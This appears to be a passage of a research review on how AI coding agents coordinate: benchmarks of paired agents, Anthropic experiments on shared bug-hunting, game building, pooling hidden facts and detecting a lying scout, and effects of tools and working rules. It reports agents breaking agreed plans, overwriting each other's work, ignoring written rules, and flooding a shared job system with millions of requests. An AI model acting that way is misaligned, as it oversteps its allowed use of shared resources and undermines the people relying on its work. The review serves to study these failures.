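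Some pairs of requests require changes to the same code. For example, one user wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and the other wants it sorted in descending order. A single line could do both, but each agent may replace the existing line with one that serves only its own user. Other pairs depend on a shared interface, the form in which one part of a program passes data to another. If one agent writes a function that returns a list and the other agent's code expects a dictionary, their changes merge without a conflict but do not work together.

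The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the final program met both requests.

| Arrangement | Requests compete for the same code | Requests depend on a shared interface |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent with both requests** | 62 | 86 |
| **Two agents, one after the other** | 54 | 77 |
| **Two agents at once, unaware of each other** | 16 | 57 |
| **Aware of each other, without messages** | 26 | 60 |
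| **With messages through a shared file** | 20 | 63 |
| **Told to announce and reconcile every change, through a shared file** | 22 | 71 |
| **The same, through separate inboxes** | 32 | 77 |
| **With messages and the partner's request** | 56 | 83 |

Telling the agents about each other made no significant difference, and letting them exchange messages closed only part of the gap between the success rates of one agent and two. Six combinations of other models and software showed the same pattern. On requests that competed for the same code, these combinations succeeded on average 60% of the time with one agent and 19% with two agents that were unaware of each other.

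The message logs show that agents often failed to influence each other because their messages were read late or not at all. In at least 94% of runs with a channel, both agents sent messages, and they usually discussed the right piece of code. But they mostly checked for messages at the start and end of a turn. About a third of the messages were never read, and the receiver read only 21–23% before making its first edit. The shared food orders described earlier often failed for a similar reason.

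Delivering messages promptly is not enough, though. CooperBench put every message directly into the partner's next step, and agents still broke their promises. Even Opus 4.8 agents that had agreed on a correct design sometimes failed. In some runs each agent left the merging to the other, and in others both avoided the disputed code. Mediratta and colleagues found that the agents often tried to keep their agreements, which is a more hopeful result than CooperBench's.

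Giving each agent its partner's request and telling them to solve both problems together helped much more than the channel alone. The agents then named an owner for the disputed code in 85% of conversations about competing requests. Merge conflicts fell from 67% of runs to 18%, and runs with a named owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. However, in 15% of these conversations, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew, which would not be practical with a hundred agents.

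More information could also make agents more likely to overwrite each other's work. When two agents worked in turn, the second overwrote the first one's work in 15% of hand-offs if it saw only the current program, and in 30% if it also saw a record of who had changed what. The transcripts suggest that agents without the record sometimes treated the earlier code as existing behaviour to build on. Agents with the record often compared the other agent's edits with their own instructions, treated the edits as mistakes and replaced them.

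### Work that agents can do separately

All of these tests used tasks that require coordination. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which agents depended on each other much less. The experiment gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same instructions to search 15 open-source projects for security flaws and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were real and new. For comparison, other agents searched assigned parts of the code without any contact.

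Using Claude Mythos Preview, the agents with a forum found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. But the agents with a forum also used about four times as many tokens and could search anywhere, while the separate agents were told to search only the core parts of each project. Roughly half of the 266 flaws lay outside those parts. In the core code alone, the agents with a forum found about five flaws per million tokens and the separate agents about three, which Anthropic considers comparable. The agents with a forum found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found.

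The agents with a forum built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. They may have done so in response to what others were doing, but the two groups also differed in where they could search and how long they worked, so the experiment doesn't show how much the forum contributed. An agent that missed a flaw didn't spoil anyone else's work, so the group could do well even if its members often ignored each other.

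The choice of model made a large difference. A group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws. The difference may reflect skill at finding flaws more than skill at coordinating.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) tested the newer Claude Opus 5.5 on writing whole programs, either alone or with helper agents that it started. On one benchmark, it scored 94.4 alone and 90.5 with helpers, and the runs with helpers cost 1.4 times as much. In longer runs, helpers raised its final scores by 2.9 and 10.2 points. Each comparison used one run per task. The helpers worked for a single lead agent, so nobody had to reconcile the plans of two independent users.

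Tasks that seem separate can become interdependent if agents share a resource. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with automated requests, up to 30 per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

### Building a game together

Larger software projects create many more dependencies, because each agent's code has to work with everyone else's. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play on the web. Each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared repository. Some groups had only a general instruction to form teams, some had prescribed roles, and some had an agent as chief executive. These differences in organization had little effect, and all the games were bad. They did not run at human speed, and their controls were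 incomprehensible.

Anthropic used two measures of how well the agents worked together. One was the share of proposed changes that ended up in the main version of the game. The other was code sharing, or how much of the code in an agent's files came from others. Files count for more when the agent wrote a larger proportion of their code. For example, if an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If it wrote half of each, its score is 0.5.

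Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents often worked on the same files, but few of their changes were compatible enough to merge. Groups of 80 proposed 876 and 980 changes, most of which they never completed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes by keeping to their own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model tested whose agents both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes.

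Keeping to separate files is a reasonable way to coordinate, and human programmers do it too. Agents that work this way don't need to track each other's intentions unless their parts have to change together. Opus 4.8's good results in this experiment are therefore consistent with its poor results when two requests competed for the same code. Sonnet 5's results suggest that newer models are learning to handle overlapping work, but neither measure shows whether an agent changed its plan in response to a message.

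Newer models also seem to handle larger teams better. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning for teams of simulated robots, average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. Success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable as teams grew, while those for weaker models fell sharply. Exchanging messages generally helped, but only partly made up for the lack of a central view of the situation.

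### Facts scattered among the members

In another of Anthropic's experiments, the agents only had to pool what they knew, with no code to merge. Groups of four discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. In this setup, which psychologists call a hidden profile, every member knew the facts that favoured the worse option, but the decisive facts for the better one were split among them.

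Suppose all four members know the same three good things about candidate X, and each also knows a different good thing about candidate Y. Each member prefers X, three points to one. Together they know four points for Y and three for X, so they should choose Y if all the points count equally. If they only announce which candidate they prefer, they will agree on X immediately. To choose Y, they have to share the points that only they know and change their minds when they hear the others' points.

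A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs, while groups running on the other Claude models tested did so in only 17–36%. Random guessing would have been correct 50% of the time, so after discussion the groups on the other models usually chose the option that the shared facts favoured.

The vote alone does not show whether members kept their facts to themselves or heard the decisive facts and ignored them. Anthropic could test this by putting one member's private fact into a message to the others and checking whether their votes changed. A change would suggest that members had failed to signal what they knew, and no change would suggest that they had failed to listen.

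Agents also need to recognize when not to trust a message. Anthropic tested this by having an agent choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could detect the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%. Believing every message would have helped an agent with the hidden profile but hurt it in this test.

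### Models, tools or set-up?

The models are clearly part of the problem, because results varied widely between models in the same set-up. Mythos 5 groups pooled their facts where other Claude models failed, and Sonnet 5 agents shared code that Sonnet 4.6 agents could not merge. Human pairs succeeded on CooperBench, which also suggests that its restrictions can be overcome. But their result is hard to reconcile with Du and colleagues' audit, which found faulty tests in more than a quarter of the tasks. With that many faulty tests, human pairs should struggle to solve nine out of ten randomly selected tasks. The pairs may have worked on a better set of tasks, or the audit may have been too strict.

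How well agents coordinate also depends on their tools. Mediratta and colleagues got much better results from the same model by having the agents take turns, which used about as many tokens as working at once. Taking turns is easy to arrange for two agents, but with a hundred, each would have to wait for the other 99. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats coordination as a scheduling problem. A planner looks for conflicts before the work starts, because agents edit code within seconds and a warning may come too late. Each agent's work can look correct on its own copy, so the damage often appears only when someone combines the copies.

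The choice of tasks makes the agents look worse than they would in everyday work. CooperBench and the tests by Mediratta and colleagues deliberately use features and requests that interfere with each other, so their failure rates do not measure how often agents would clash in an ordinary project. The single agent they use for comparison also has the advantage of seeing both requests from the start, as does the coordinator in Paliskara and colleagues' tests.

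An experiment by Du and colleagues partly separates the effects of the agents' behaviour from those of the rules they work under. New teams were given working rules that earlier teams had developed, such as requiring a review and up-to-date test results before anyone changes a shared interface. Teams without the rules passed 25% of the tests of their software's behaviour. Teams that received the rules as text passed 35%, and teams whose software also enforced them passed 41%. The advantage of enforcement over text alone was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 16 percentage points. If the advantage is real, agents that could read the rules still did not follow them reliably, and enforcement partly made up for this without making the agents better at heeding what they were told.
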